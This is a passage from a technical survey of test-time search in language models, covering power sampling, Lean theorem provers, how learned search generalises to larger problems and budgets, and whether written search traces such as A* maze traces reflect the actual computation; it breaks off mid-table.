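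Later work made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends a group of partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones. It is 7 to 40 times faster than the MCMC version at similar accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and cuts latency more than tenfold. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewriting but concentrates it where the model is uncertain.

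Karan and Du's comparison lacked a simpler baseline that also makes several attempts. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) added one. It runs 16 low-temperature samples in parallel, and after every 64 tokens it copies the four most probable and drops the rest, which is close to a beam search with random proposals. On MATH-500, this baseline did almost as well as Power-SMC.

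| Model | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Copying the most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, instruction-tuned | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the copying method did worse than Power-SMC, but plain best-of-n, which picks the sample with the highest average log-probability, did slightly better than Power-SMC on all three models.

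Talwar and colleagues also found that existing samplers don't reach their target distribution. One Power-SMC run started with 64 partial answers, but the final answers had only six distinct beginnings. To test the target itself, they fine-tuned models to match it. The instruction-tuned Qwen model improved to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, but the base model collapsed into answers that were far too short. Stahlberg and Byrne had found the same problem with exact search in translation. Power sampling seems to work on base models partly because the samplers don't fully reach the target.

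Power sampling also works badly with majority voting. In the example with openings A and B, suppose A leads to a wrong answer and the three continuations of B are different routes to the right one. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many samples succeeds. Power sampling with α = 2 gives the right answer 43% of the time, so the vote fails. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested votes over eight samples with three models on three benchmarks. Power sampling with α = 4 lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The share of correct samples can rise while the vote gets worse, because the share of the most common wrong answer may rise more.

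The strongest evidence against treating power sampling as a replacement for reinforcement learning comes from harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) compares the two methods with the same limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, but the models trained with reinforcement learning still scored about 10 points higher. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with power sampling, 16.7% with greedy decoding and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Across two model sizes and two years of AIME, power sampling never did meaningfully better than greedy decoding. It also raised the share of answers that ended without a final result from 12.2% to 22.4%.

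Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the trained model's advantage on 120 AIME problems. They ran the base and trained models together and used the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This hybrid scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. Reinforcement learning had changed few token choices, but sharpening the base model's own preferences didn't reproduce those changes.

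With 256 attempts each, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The hybrid used more compute per token because it runs two models for every token. The trained model's answers were also about twice as long as the base model's (about 6,500 tokens against 3,200), so the base model could make two attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for one.

### Theorem provers with the same checker

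Formal theorem proving solves one problem in comparing systems fairly, because the same exact verifier checks every system's proofs. Researchers state a theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant.

Tree-search provers build a proof one step at a time. After each step, Lean returns the goals that remain, and a program chooses which partial proof to extend. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. Whole-proof provers let a model reason at length and write a complete proof before Lean checks it. Newer agents run such a model in a loop, sending Lean's error messages back to it for another attempt.

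A prover that can see the remaining goals can sometimes write a much shorter proof. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes a competition problem that its step-by-step prover finished with one command, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which generates whole proofs, wrote more than 2,000 lines. A few selected examples can't establish that proving step by step is better in general, but they show what a model gains from feedback during the proof. Tree search can also keep several strategies open, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) proposes it for agents that stay with their first idea.

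Sampling more whole proofs independently soon yields diminishing returns. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) trains a model to do more of its proof search before it answers, which largely removes the need for rounds of repair. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition, the prover solved 48 with 32 attempts per problem and 59 with 64. Increasing the number of attempts another 32-fold, to 2,048, raised the total to 93.

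In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) put a general model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a simple loop. The model writes a proof, receives Lean's errors, updates its short notes and tries again, up to 50 times. It can also search Lean's mathematics library. The agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run per problem. In a separate test on 100 of the problems, a general model without the loop solved about 5% with 20 independent attempts at each. The main run also allowed more thinking per attempt, so the loop doesn't explain the whole difference. But when the researchers added the agent's parts one by one, error feedback produced the largest gain.

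Gu and colleagues had found that models did worse when they built on earlier answers than when they started afresh. Lean's error messages probably explain the different result here, since they give the model new information about what failed and where. The model also proved 7% more theorems, at 20% lower cost, when it kept its own notes than when it was shown the last five attempts in full.

The published PutnamBench results show how hard it still is to compare provers fairly, even with a shared verifier.

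| Prover | How it searches | Problems solved | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | Independent whole proofs | 13.8% | 2,048 proofs per problem |
| Requena and colleagues' agent | Whole proofs with repeated repair | 54.7% | One run of up to 50 rounds |
| Hilbert | Splits a theorem into smaller goals | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Repair, library search and smaller lemmas | 87.9% | Ten days on one type of GPU per problem |

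AlphaProof scored 56% on the same benchmark, close to the minimal agent's score, but it used a different model and extensive specialised training. Training compute varies widely even among tree-search provers. *NanoProof* (2026) used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. It solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem, while AlphaProof solved nearly all of it.

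The number of attempts is also much less informative than it used to be. In a discussion that Xue (2026) joined on the Lean community's chat, one participant pointed out that a model may now call Lean many times before it submits a proof. One attempt by such an agent can include dozens of failed proofs, so its pass@1 isn't comparable with that of a model that writes a single proof. Requena and colleagues also report token counts, and their agent matched Hilbert's single-run score using about a hundredth as many tokens. More than 70% of the agent's tokens were input, and providers usually charge less for input than for output.

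Hand-written loops around general models can now prove more than specially trained models could a year or two ago. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) coordinates agents that plan, check and write Lean, and revises the whole plan when a proof fails. It proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition without fine-tuning. By August 25, 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems on PutnamBench, spending an average of about $74 and six hours per problem, and $1,469 on the most expensive one. Now that the benchmark is fully solved, cost and time are more informative than the score.

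A newer test, ProofBench, fixes more of the conditions. According to the research group Epoch AI, each model gets the same 100 private problems, the same tools and up to 40 turns per problem. However, a turn can contain any number of tokens, and the test compares models, not search procedures. To decide between kinds of search, researchers would have to use one model to run a step-by-step tree search, to generate independent proofs, and to act as an agent that repairs its failed attempts. They would then have to plot the problems solved against total compute, including the time Lean takes to check each attempt.

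## Testing a learned search on new problems, sizes and budgets

A learned search that beats hand-designed decoding at equal compute has done so only on problems like those in the comparison. Its users will also want to run it on other problems, including larger ones, and perhaps with more tokens than it used in training, and each of these changes needs its own test.

### Four tests and what counts as passing

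| Test | What changes | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen instances | The particular numbers, graph or question | About the same accuracy as on the training problems |
| Larger problems | Depth, options per step, or length of the input | Accuracy that falls no faster with size than that of a fixed search with the same number of steps |
| Larger budgets | Tokens or steps allowed per problem | Higher accuracy at several times the training budget than at the training budget |
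| New kinds of task | The rules of the problem | Better results than before the search training, and than a simple hand-designed search at equal compute |

The tests usually get harder down the table, though a search can gain from a larger budget and still fail on deeper problems.

A test on unseen instances needs problems that differ from the training problems in more than order or labels. Reordering the numbers in a Countdown puzzle from 1, 4, 6 and 8 to 8, 6, 4 and 1 doesn't make a new puzzle, and renaming the points of a graph doesn't make a new graph. The problems must also require search. Nwadike and colleagues warn that shortcuts can produce the same answers as a search, and that overlap with the training data can turn a reasoning test into a memory test. The Stream of Search model passed a fair version of this test, solving nearly as many Countdown puzzles with new targets as with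 familiar ones.

A hand-designed search takes the same steps on any task that fits its format, but its evaluator and settings may not suit a new task. An evaluator that is accurate enough for short solutions may not be for long ones, since one that chooses correctly 90% of the time gets ten steps in a row right only 35% of the time. Its accuracy may also drop, as Cinquin and Pleiss found for scores deep in a solution and on unfamiliar problems. In Monte Carlo tree search, an exploration constant of 1 suits values between 0 and 1. If a new task has scores from 0 to 100, the exploration bonus becomes negligible and the search nearly always returns to the branch with the best average. Engineers can at least see which part no longer fits and replace it without retraining anything else.

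### Choosing nodes in a hidden tree

*Transformers in the Dark* tests whether a model can act as the controller when every other part of the search is supplied. Kim and colleagues used binary trees with 126 nodes in six levels below the root. Eight of the 64 leaves carry rewards between 0.1 and 1, and the rest carry none. At first the model sees only the root. When it visits a node, a program reveals the node's children and a noisy estimate of the average reward that a random walk from there would reach. The model then picks any node it has seen but not visited. It succeeds if it reaches the leaf with the highest reward within 50 picks. A second task uses a four-by-four grid with walls, where each node of the tree is a path through the grid.

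The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on traces of several hand-written algorithms. The simplest algorithms pick an unvisited node at random, or pick a child of the node with the best score. Others walk down from the root at every step, as Monte Carlo tree search does. The transformers got about the same results as the algorithms they imitated. They also made nearly the same choices as the simple algorithms, but their choices differed noticeably from those of the algorithms that walk down from the root. This is probably in part because the traces left out the walk, so the model had to do it without writing it down. Equal scores on familiar trees therefore don't guarantee that a model has learned the algorithm, and the difference could matter on unfamiliar trees.

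Kim and colleagues then tested the models under new conditions, with more than 50 steps, trees deeper than six levels, fewer rewarded leaves and grids with fewer walls. The models generally did well when conditions differed slightly from training and worse when they differed more. On the grids, the models kept following their algorithms reasonably well past 50 steps. Deeper trees were the hardest change, and the researchers suspect that short contexts and small models were the cause. Each test used 1,000 runs but only ten new problems, so the results cover less of the variety of possible trees than the number of runs suggests.

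The paper also proves that a transformer can carry out these algorithms exactly. Three layers are enough for the rule that follows the best score, but representing each token takes 10 + T × B numbers, where T is the number of steps and B is the number of children per node. In a binary tree, that is 110 numbers for 50 steps and 1,010 for 500 steps. The proof uses a wider network for each larger budget, so it doesn't show that one network can handle every size.

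Existing language models did worse than some of the hand-written algorithms on 200 of these trees. Untuned Qwen3-8B did no better than picking at random, with or without its thinking mode. The other models were versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best models.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B helped, but on a different task, in which the model must get from one academic paper to another by moving between papers that share an author. The training traces came from Gemini 2.5 Flash combined with a hand-written Monte Carlo-style rule. The table shows how often the search reached the target paper.

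| Model | The model chooses the next paper | The hand-written rule chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 54.8% |

In the right-hand column, the same code makes the choices in both rows, so the rise from 28.6% to 54.8% almost certainly comes from the fine-tuned model scoring the paths better. Fine-tuning clearly improved the search as a whole, but this improvement is much weaker evidence that the model became a better controller, which is what the hidden trees were meant to test.

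### Graphs that need a longer lookahead

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) studied problem size with a simpler task. The model reads a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and names the next point on a route. They measure difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps a search must explore before it can tell which way to go first. If only one connection leaves the start, the lookahead is 1, however far away the goal is.

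Random graphs rarely need a lookahead above 2, and a small transformer trained on them failed when the lookahead was larger. A model trained on an even mix of lookaheads was almost perfect on new graphs of the same size. However, when the training graphs had lookaheads of at most 12, the model could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

The researchers traced this failure to the algorithm inside the network. For each point, the network keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, which can double the distance they cover, so four layers are enough for 16 steps. The trained model often merged smaller sets than it could have, because it had more layers than it needed for a lookahead of 12 and nothing in training pushed it to go further.

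Larger graphs were also harder to learn. With the number of layers fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't reliably help. Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers bigger would not be enough to give them robust search.

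The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found this for models that learned the connections during training instead of reading them in the prompt.

More hopefully, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from a single small graph with its points renamed in every possible way. They also prove that it then works on every directed graph with the same number of points, including graphs with loops. They tested this on 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs with 16 points, and the trained model eventually chose a correct move in all of them. However, they set the first layer by hand, and the network has a separate slot for each point, so a graph with 17 points would need a different network.

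They also prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check whether a move leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 33 for eight. The proof shows that some setting of the weights can do this, but training may stop at a setting that does less, as Saparov and colleagues' model shows.

### Where reasoning models break down

Reasoning models do much better than small transformers on graph problems, partly because older tests were easy. On NLGraph, a set of graph problems, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, calculated that even the hard problems in this set have an average lookahead below 2. They built new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches leaving the start. Accuracy fell abruptly, mostly at lookaheads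 between 100 and 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the larger o3 model solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of those with more.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had earlier found a similar collapse on puzzles, and had also found that models wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them. Critics objected that some of those puzzles need so many moves that a full answer wouldn't fit within the token limit. This objection doesn't apply to the graph problems, because the reasoning models rarely reached the limit on them. The models also wrote less on these problems as the lookahead grew.

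They also failed on long chains, where there is only one way to go. When the prompt listed the connections of a chain in the order of travel, accuracy was nearly perfect, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right entry in a long shuffled list. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's traces that wrongly concluded there was no path. In 15, the model had overlooked a connection partway along the route. In the other five, it had missed one of the branches at the start, then explored the remaining branch correctly. A program that stores the connections in a table would not overlook them, which is a good reason to have a program keep track of them instead of the model on large problems.

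The same graphs were harder to search when each connection was written as a sentence, such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal". Accuracy at choosing the next step of a proof collapsed at a lookahead of around 16 to 32. For problems with two branches, it levelled off at about 50%, which is what guessing would give, so scores on larger problems have to be compared with chance.

How much these limits matter depends on the problems people need to solve. In two of the real-world graph collections that Rameshkumar and colleagues examined, the 99th percentile for lookahead was 100. But in a collection of mathematical proofs, half had at least 16 lines, and the number of lines is a rough proxy for lookahead.

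### Wandering through the options

A model can also fail because its search is unsystematic. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls a search systematic if every step follows the rules of the problem, the search reaches a solution, and it visits only states needed to find a solution or rule out an alternative. The paper calls any other search wandering.

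They use a simple formula to show why wandering is easy to miss. Suppose a model searches a binary tree of depth d that contains m solutions, and at each choice it overlooks a needed branch with probability 1 − q. With plenty of time, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

For q = 0.9, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 69% |
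| 40 | 2% | 12% |

With eight solutions per problem, this model would look almost perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems. The formula overestimates the model's success rate because it assumes that the model loses each solution independently, when in fact solutions that share an early branch are lost together.

To measure wandering, Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. The list 1, 1, 2, for example, has three. All six models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined faster. The test measures coverage well, but it is stricter than most uses require, since a user who wants one answer doesn't need all of them. Some of the decline may also come from models running out of room to write long lists.

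In some traces, the model keeps repeating the same attempts. In the Game of 24 with 2, 8, 12 and 13, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, with other attempts in between. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, repeated the same two ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. The solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12).

A model's statements about its own exploration are a poor guide to how much it explores. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces. But the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how rare or how new their next choices were, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The models also stayed closer to what they had already tried than all but one of the comparison methods did. A tester should therefore count the distinct states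 a model visits instead of looking for words such as "explore" or "try something else".

### What newer models have changed

Some of these results date quickly. In April 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 200 puzzles from each of its benchmarks, and none of the three solved a single one. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 got these results on 50 puzzles of each kind:

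| Puzzle | Solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 54% | 50,794 |
| Snowflake, hard set | 100% | 3,797 |
| Maze-Hard | 26% | 14,319 |

The improvement is large, but the search is still far from reliable. Opus 5.5 failed on 23 of the 50 Sudoku puzzles. In 14 of those failures it reached the token cap, so the budget may have been too small. Three of its wrong answers broke the rules of Sudoku, which a few lines of code could have caught. The model also cost about a dollar per puzzle, far more than an ordinary Sudoku program would.

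Accuracy also differs between models. On the mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4%, Opus 4.7 about 30% and GPT-5.5 96%. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 scored only 15%, so most of its success depended on reasoning before it answered. The paper cautions that high accuracy on mazes doesn't imply visual planning.

More recent models may also continue to reason for longer as problems grow. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the number of thinking tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro used rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models of 2025 had begun to write less. The paper takes this as evidence of systematic step-by-step work. It also finds that the model split one large joint search into a series of simple lookups. This is an excellent way to solve the problem, but it makes success on larger versions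 weak evidence of how the model would perform on problems that can't be split this way.

### Budgets beyond training

Many learned searches improve with more tokens only up to the amount they used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought), calls improvement past that point compute extrapolation. The term applies to any learned way of using compute, including adding agents to a team.

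The definition needs a figure for how much compute the model used per task in training. Tillman uses the lowest N such that at least 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less, rather than the maximum, which a single unusually long task could set. Suppose compute is proportional to tokens, and training included 10,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens and one of 10 million. The long task accounts for just under 1% of the total, so N is 100,000 tokens. Two such tasks would account for almost 2%, so N would be 10 million.

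Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If accuracy improves up to 2 million tokens and N is 100,000, the ceiling is 20.
- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. Suppose accuracy is 40% at N and the trend predicts 60% at 4N. If the model scores 52%, it has made 12 of the predicted 20 points, so the slope at 4N is 0.6.

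A slope of 1 means the trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute does not help. Unlike a learned search, best-of-n has no training budget to exceed.

Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably couldn't extrapolate, and that companies began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know how much compute each task used in training. If Tillman is right, testing for dangerous capabilities also becomes harder, since a model that looks safe at an ordinary budget may do much more with a larger one.

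### Training a model to use extra compute

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, found that several open reasoning models gained almost nothing on AIME 2025 when their token limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000. They use a simple theoretical model to explain when extra tokens should help. Suppose a language model guesses repeatedly and can always tell whether a guess is right. Its success then follows the pass@k formula, so if each guess fails 90% of the time, ten guesses all fail 35% of the time and 40 guesses all fail 1.5% of the time. A bigger budget allows more guesses, so the language model improves without further training. More guesses don't help if it can't tell which ones are right.

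Their experiments support this. Countdown answers are easy to check, and a Llama-3.2-3B model trained on Countdown with a budget of up to about 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times that budget. The model rarely checked its work when multiplying large numbers, and 16 times the budget added at most 2 points there. After fine-tuning on solutions that included checks, it also benefited from more tokens on multiplication.

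The training method also matters. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers, including the token that ends them. Some of that probability shifts to continuing the response, for example with another check or attempt. When Setlur and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong answers, the number of attempts per solution stopped growing.

They also found that the training budget has to suit the problems. Too small a budget penalises long searches that would have succeeded, so the model learns to stop early, and too large a budget makes training unstable. Their rule of thumb is to choose the smallest budget at which doubling the tokens multiplies accuracy by no more than 1.2. If accuracy is 30% at 4,000 tokens, 40% at 8,000 and 44% at 16,000, the rule gives 8,000, because doubling from 4,000 multiplies accuracy by 1.33 and doubling from 8,000 multiplies it by 1.1.

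They trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems with 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000. On AIME 2025, its pass@1 rose from 35.5% to 43.8% and its pass@32 from 65.2% to 67.2%, and accuracy kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice the largest budget used in this training. But Qwen3's developers had already trained the model on outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens, so the result may partly reflect that earlier training. The Countdown result is better evidence of extrapolation because the test budget exceeded the training budget by a larger factor and the comparison with multiplication suggests a cause.

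Other methods avoid the problem by keeping the context short. In *IterResearch* (2025), an agent replaces its full history with a report of limited length and updates it after every round. The model's input in the hundredth round is then much like its input in the tenth, so a model trained on short tasks can continue for longer. This works only if the report keeps the information that later rounds will need. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) also aims to enable long searches by using reinforcement learning on short ones. It counts any gain beyond the training budget as extrapolation, which is a less demanding standard than requiring a high slope.

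### New kinds of task

Learned search is usually trained on mathematics and code, so researchers often test whether it transfers between them, with mixed results. In Karan and Du's experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made a Qwen model better at code but made Phi-3.5-mini worse. The Qwen gain is weak evidence that a search skill transferred, because lowering the original model's sampling temperature helped almost as much. Transfer tests should always include a baseline like this, which needs no extra training.

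Changing a problem's format can lower a model's accuracy. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) took spatial puzzles that models had answered all at once and had them solve the puzzles move by move. When models could take moves back, all of them finished more puzzles, and weaker models, which backtracked a lot, often solved more. The stronger gpt-oss-120b rarely reconsidered its early moves, and its accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it gave the whole answer at once.

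*ExplorationBench* (2026) goes further by inventing worlds with unfamiliar rules. A model starts from a few worked examples, chooses its own experiments over four rounds, and answers questions about cases it hasn't seen. The table shows accuracy in two worlds, with the best and worst of three runs.

| World and model | Before exploring | After, best run | After, worst run | With the rules supplied |
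|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 85.2% |
| First, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4% | 79.0% | 6.2% | 79.5% |
| Second, Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 96.7% |
| Second, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.7% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 100.0% |

In the second world, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered every question correctly when given the rules but scored only 59.5% after exploring, so it could apply the rules but hadn't found them all. In the first world, both models sometimes did about as well by exploring as when given the rules. These experiments test a broader skill than searching over possible answers, but they show that a model can explore an unfamiliar world well in one run and may do worse in the next.

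Open mathematics problems test a model severely on unseen instances, because no finished solution exists for it to remember. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, and for most problems nobody guided it from one idea to the next.

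The single prompt shows little about the search that followed, because one prompt can start a long chain of reasoning, thousands of independent attempts with a checker, or a team of agents under a hand-written program, and the finished manuscript could look the same in each case. The prompt also doesn't show whether the model used more compute per problem than in training, so the results can't establish that the search extrapolates to larger compute budgets. Mathematics isn't a new kind of task for such a model either, since problems with checkable answers are standard in reinforcement learning. The roughly 3,600 problems without reported progress would be just as useful to study, because logs of those attempts could show whether the model ran out of budget, never proposed the right idea, or proposed it but didn't pursue it.

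## Checking whether the written search is the real one

Logs of failed attempts are useful only if they record what the search did. Logs of an external search do, because the program that chooses each node also writes the log. They give the true order of the nodes, each node's score and the reason the search stopped. They don't explain the scores, which come from a language model. If GPT-4 rates a correct crossword word as impossible, the log will contain the rating and the pruned branch, but not why GPT-4 gave that rating. The program could ask GPT-4 for its reasons, but its answer would also need checking.

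A learned search trace consists entirely of text. When the Stream of Search model writes "Moving to Node #0,0", no program carries out the move. The line may well affect the rest of the search, since the model generates every later token with that line in its context. But the network may also have found the answer in some other way and written a plausible search that leads to it.

Three checks help to tell these cases apart. From easiest to hardest, a tester can replay the trace under the rules of the procedure, alter it and see whether the answer changes, or look inside the network. Replaying alone isn't enough, because a trace can follow every rule and still have no influence on the answer. Replaying and altering also require the raw trace, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show for their commercial models (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

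### Replaying a trace under the rules

For Countdown, a replay program tracks the remaining numbers. It checks that each operation uses two of them, that the arithmetic is right, and that each step back leads to a node that exists. The Stream of Search model would often fail this check because of its arithmetic errors.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a program that replays A\* maze traces in Searchformer's format. It keeps one list of open squares, which the search has reached but not expanded, and another of closed squares. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, reaches a square from one that isn't next to it, or closes a square that isn't open. It also rejects a trace that doesn't lead to the final path. It doesn't check that each square had the lowest total cost of any open square when it was closed, so a trace can pass without following the rule that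 makes the search A\*.

The models trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares, each with its A\* trace and a shortest path. They used the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but a smaller vocabulary reduced the number of parameters from half a billion to about 380 million. One model trained on mazes whose corridors never form loops, and another on grids with randomly placed walls. Each model then attempted 5,000 new mazes, 1,000 of each of five kinds.

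Between 92.0% and 97.7% of the corridor model's correct paths came after a valid trace, depending on the kind of maze, compared with 81.1% to 93.0% for the random-wall model. A correct path therefore doesn't guarantee a valid trace. The check is strict, though, because a single mistake makes a trace invalid. A model that gets 99.95% of its operations right will write a fully valid trace of 400 operations 82% of the time, so many of the invalid traces could be nearly perfect records of A\*.

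The figures for a second training run of the random-wall model are much lower, from 18.7% to 62.3%, probably because the table gives valid traces as a share of all answers instead of correct ones. Each figure is just below the share of mazes solved (42.6% valid and 43.3% solved, for example). If this reading is right, 91% to 98% of the correct paths had valid traces.

Invalid traces were more common on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 corridor mazes whose A\* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct paths had valid traces. These traces are a little under twice as long on average, so if the error rate per operation had stayed constant, the share of valid traces should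 have fallen only to about 78%. The model must therefore have made more errors per operation on the harder mazes.

Some traces broke no rule but had no bearing on the answer. In 8.2% of its outputs across the five kinds of maze, the corridor model wrote an acceptable search and then gave a different path from the one the search had found.

### Traces copied from other mazes

One experiment shuffled the traces to test whether their content mattered. Each maze kept its correct path but received the A\* trace of a different maze. The table shows the share of test mazes that each model solved.

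| Test mazes | Corridor model, correct traces | Corridor model, swapped traces | Random-wall model, correct traces | Random-wall model, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, same method as in training | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Corridors, many short dead ends | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Corridors, long passages | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
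| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The models with swapped traces did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although none of their own traces was valid. A corridor model trained on paths without traces solved 10.0% of the kind of maze it was trained on, so even irrelevant traces helped a great deal.

A trace of a different maze can't describe the search that solved the given one, so the experiment proves that a model can write fluent A\* text while finding its answer by other means. It doesn't prove that the models with correct traces did the same, since most of their correct paths came with valid traces that led to those paths.

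It is less clear why irrelevant text helps, though the extra passes through the network may be part of the reason. Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and swapped traces and recovered when they swapped them all, so they suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than correct content. Malformed output explains part of the random-wall result, since the model with correct traces wrote malformed text in 31.1% of its outputs, compared with 4.5% for the model with swapped traces.

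Reinforcement learning improved the answers but did not reliably improve the traces. After GRPO, the corridor model solved 89.6% of its own kind of maze, up from 79.9%, and about 98% of the correct paths still had valid traces. The random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind, but validity among its correct paths fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that its whole gain came from correct paths with invalid traces, which rose from 10.6% to 50.4% of all mazes, while correct paths with valid traces fell from 45.6% to 38.7%.

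This may mean that the trace had become meaningless, or that the model had moved to a different search that breaks A\*'s rules. The most common error after GRPO was closing a square that wasn't open, which accounted for 40.2% of all outputs, up from 18.0%. A model that had learned to skip the lines that open squares would make this error, but so would a model that wrote nonsense. A replay can't distinguish between these two cases because it tests a trace against only one procedure.

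### Trace length and difficulty

A long trace does not always mean that a problem is hard, though people often read it that way. Valmeekam and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the true A\* trace and compared it with the length of the corridor model's trace. The rank correlation was 0.98 on familiar mazes, where 1 means that both lengths rank the mazes in the same order, but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. The model also attempted 100 empty grids, which A\* solves almost immediately. It solved five, and often wrote until it ran out of its 32,000 tokens of context.

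They conclude that length is largely unrelated to difficulty. That holds for unfamiliar mazes, but on familiar ones the two were closely related, as expected of a model that has learned to imitate A\*. Tests of whether a model adapts its effort should therefore use problems unlike those in its training data. The same caution applies to the finding that Gemini 3.0 Pro's thinking tokens rose in proportion to the plan's complexity, because outsiders don't know what it trained on.

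### Altering a trace, and the evidence from larger models

These models were small and trained only on mazes, so the findings might not apply to larger, pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 corridor mazes with the A\* traces written in English.

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
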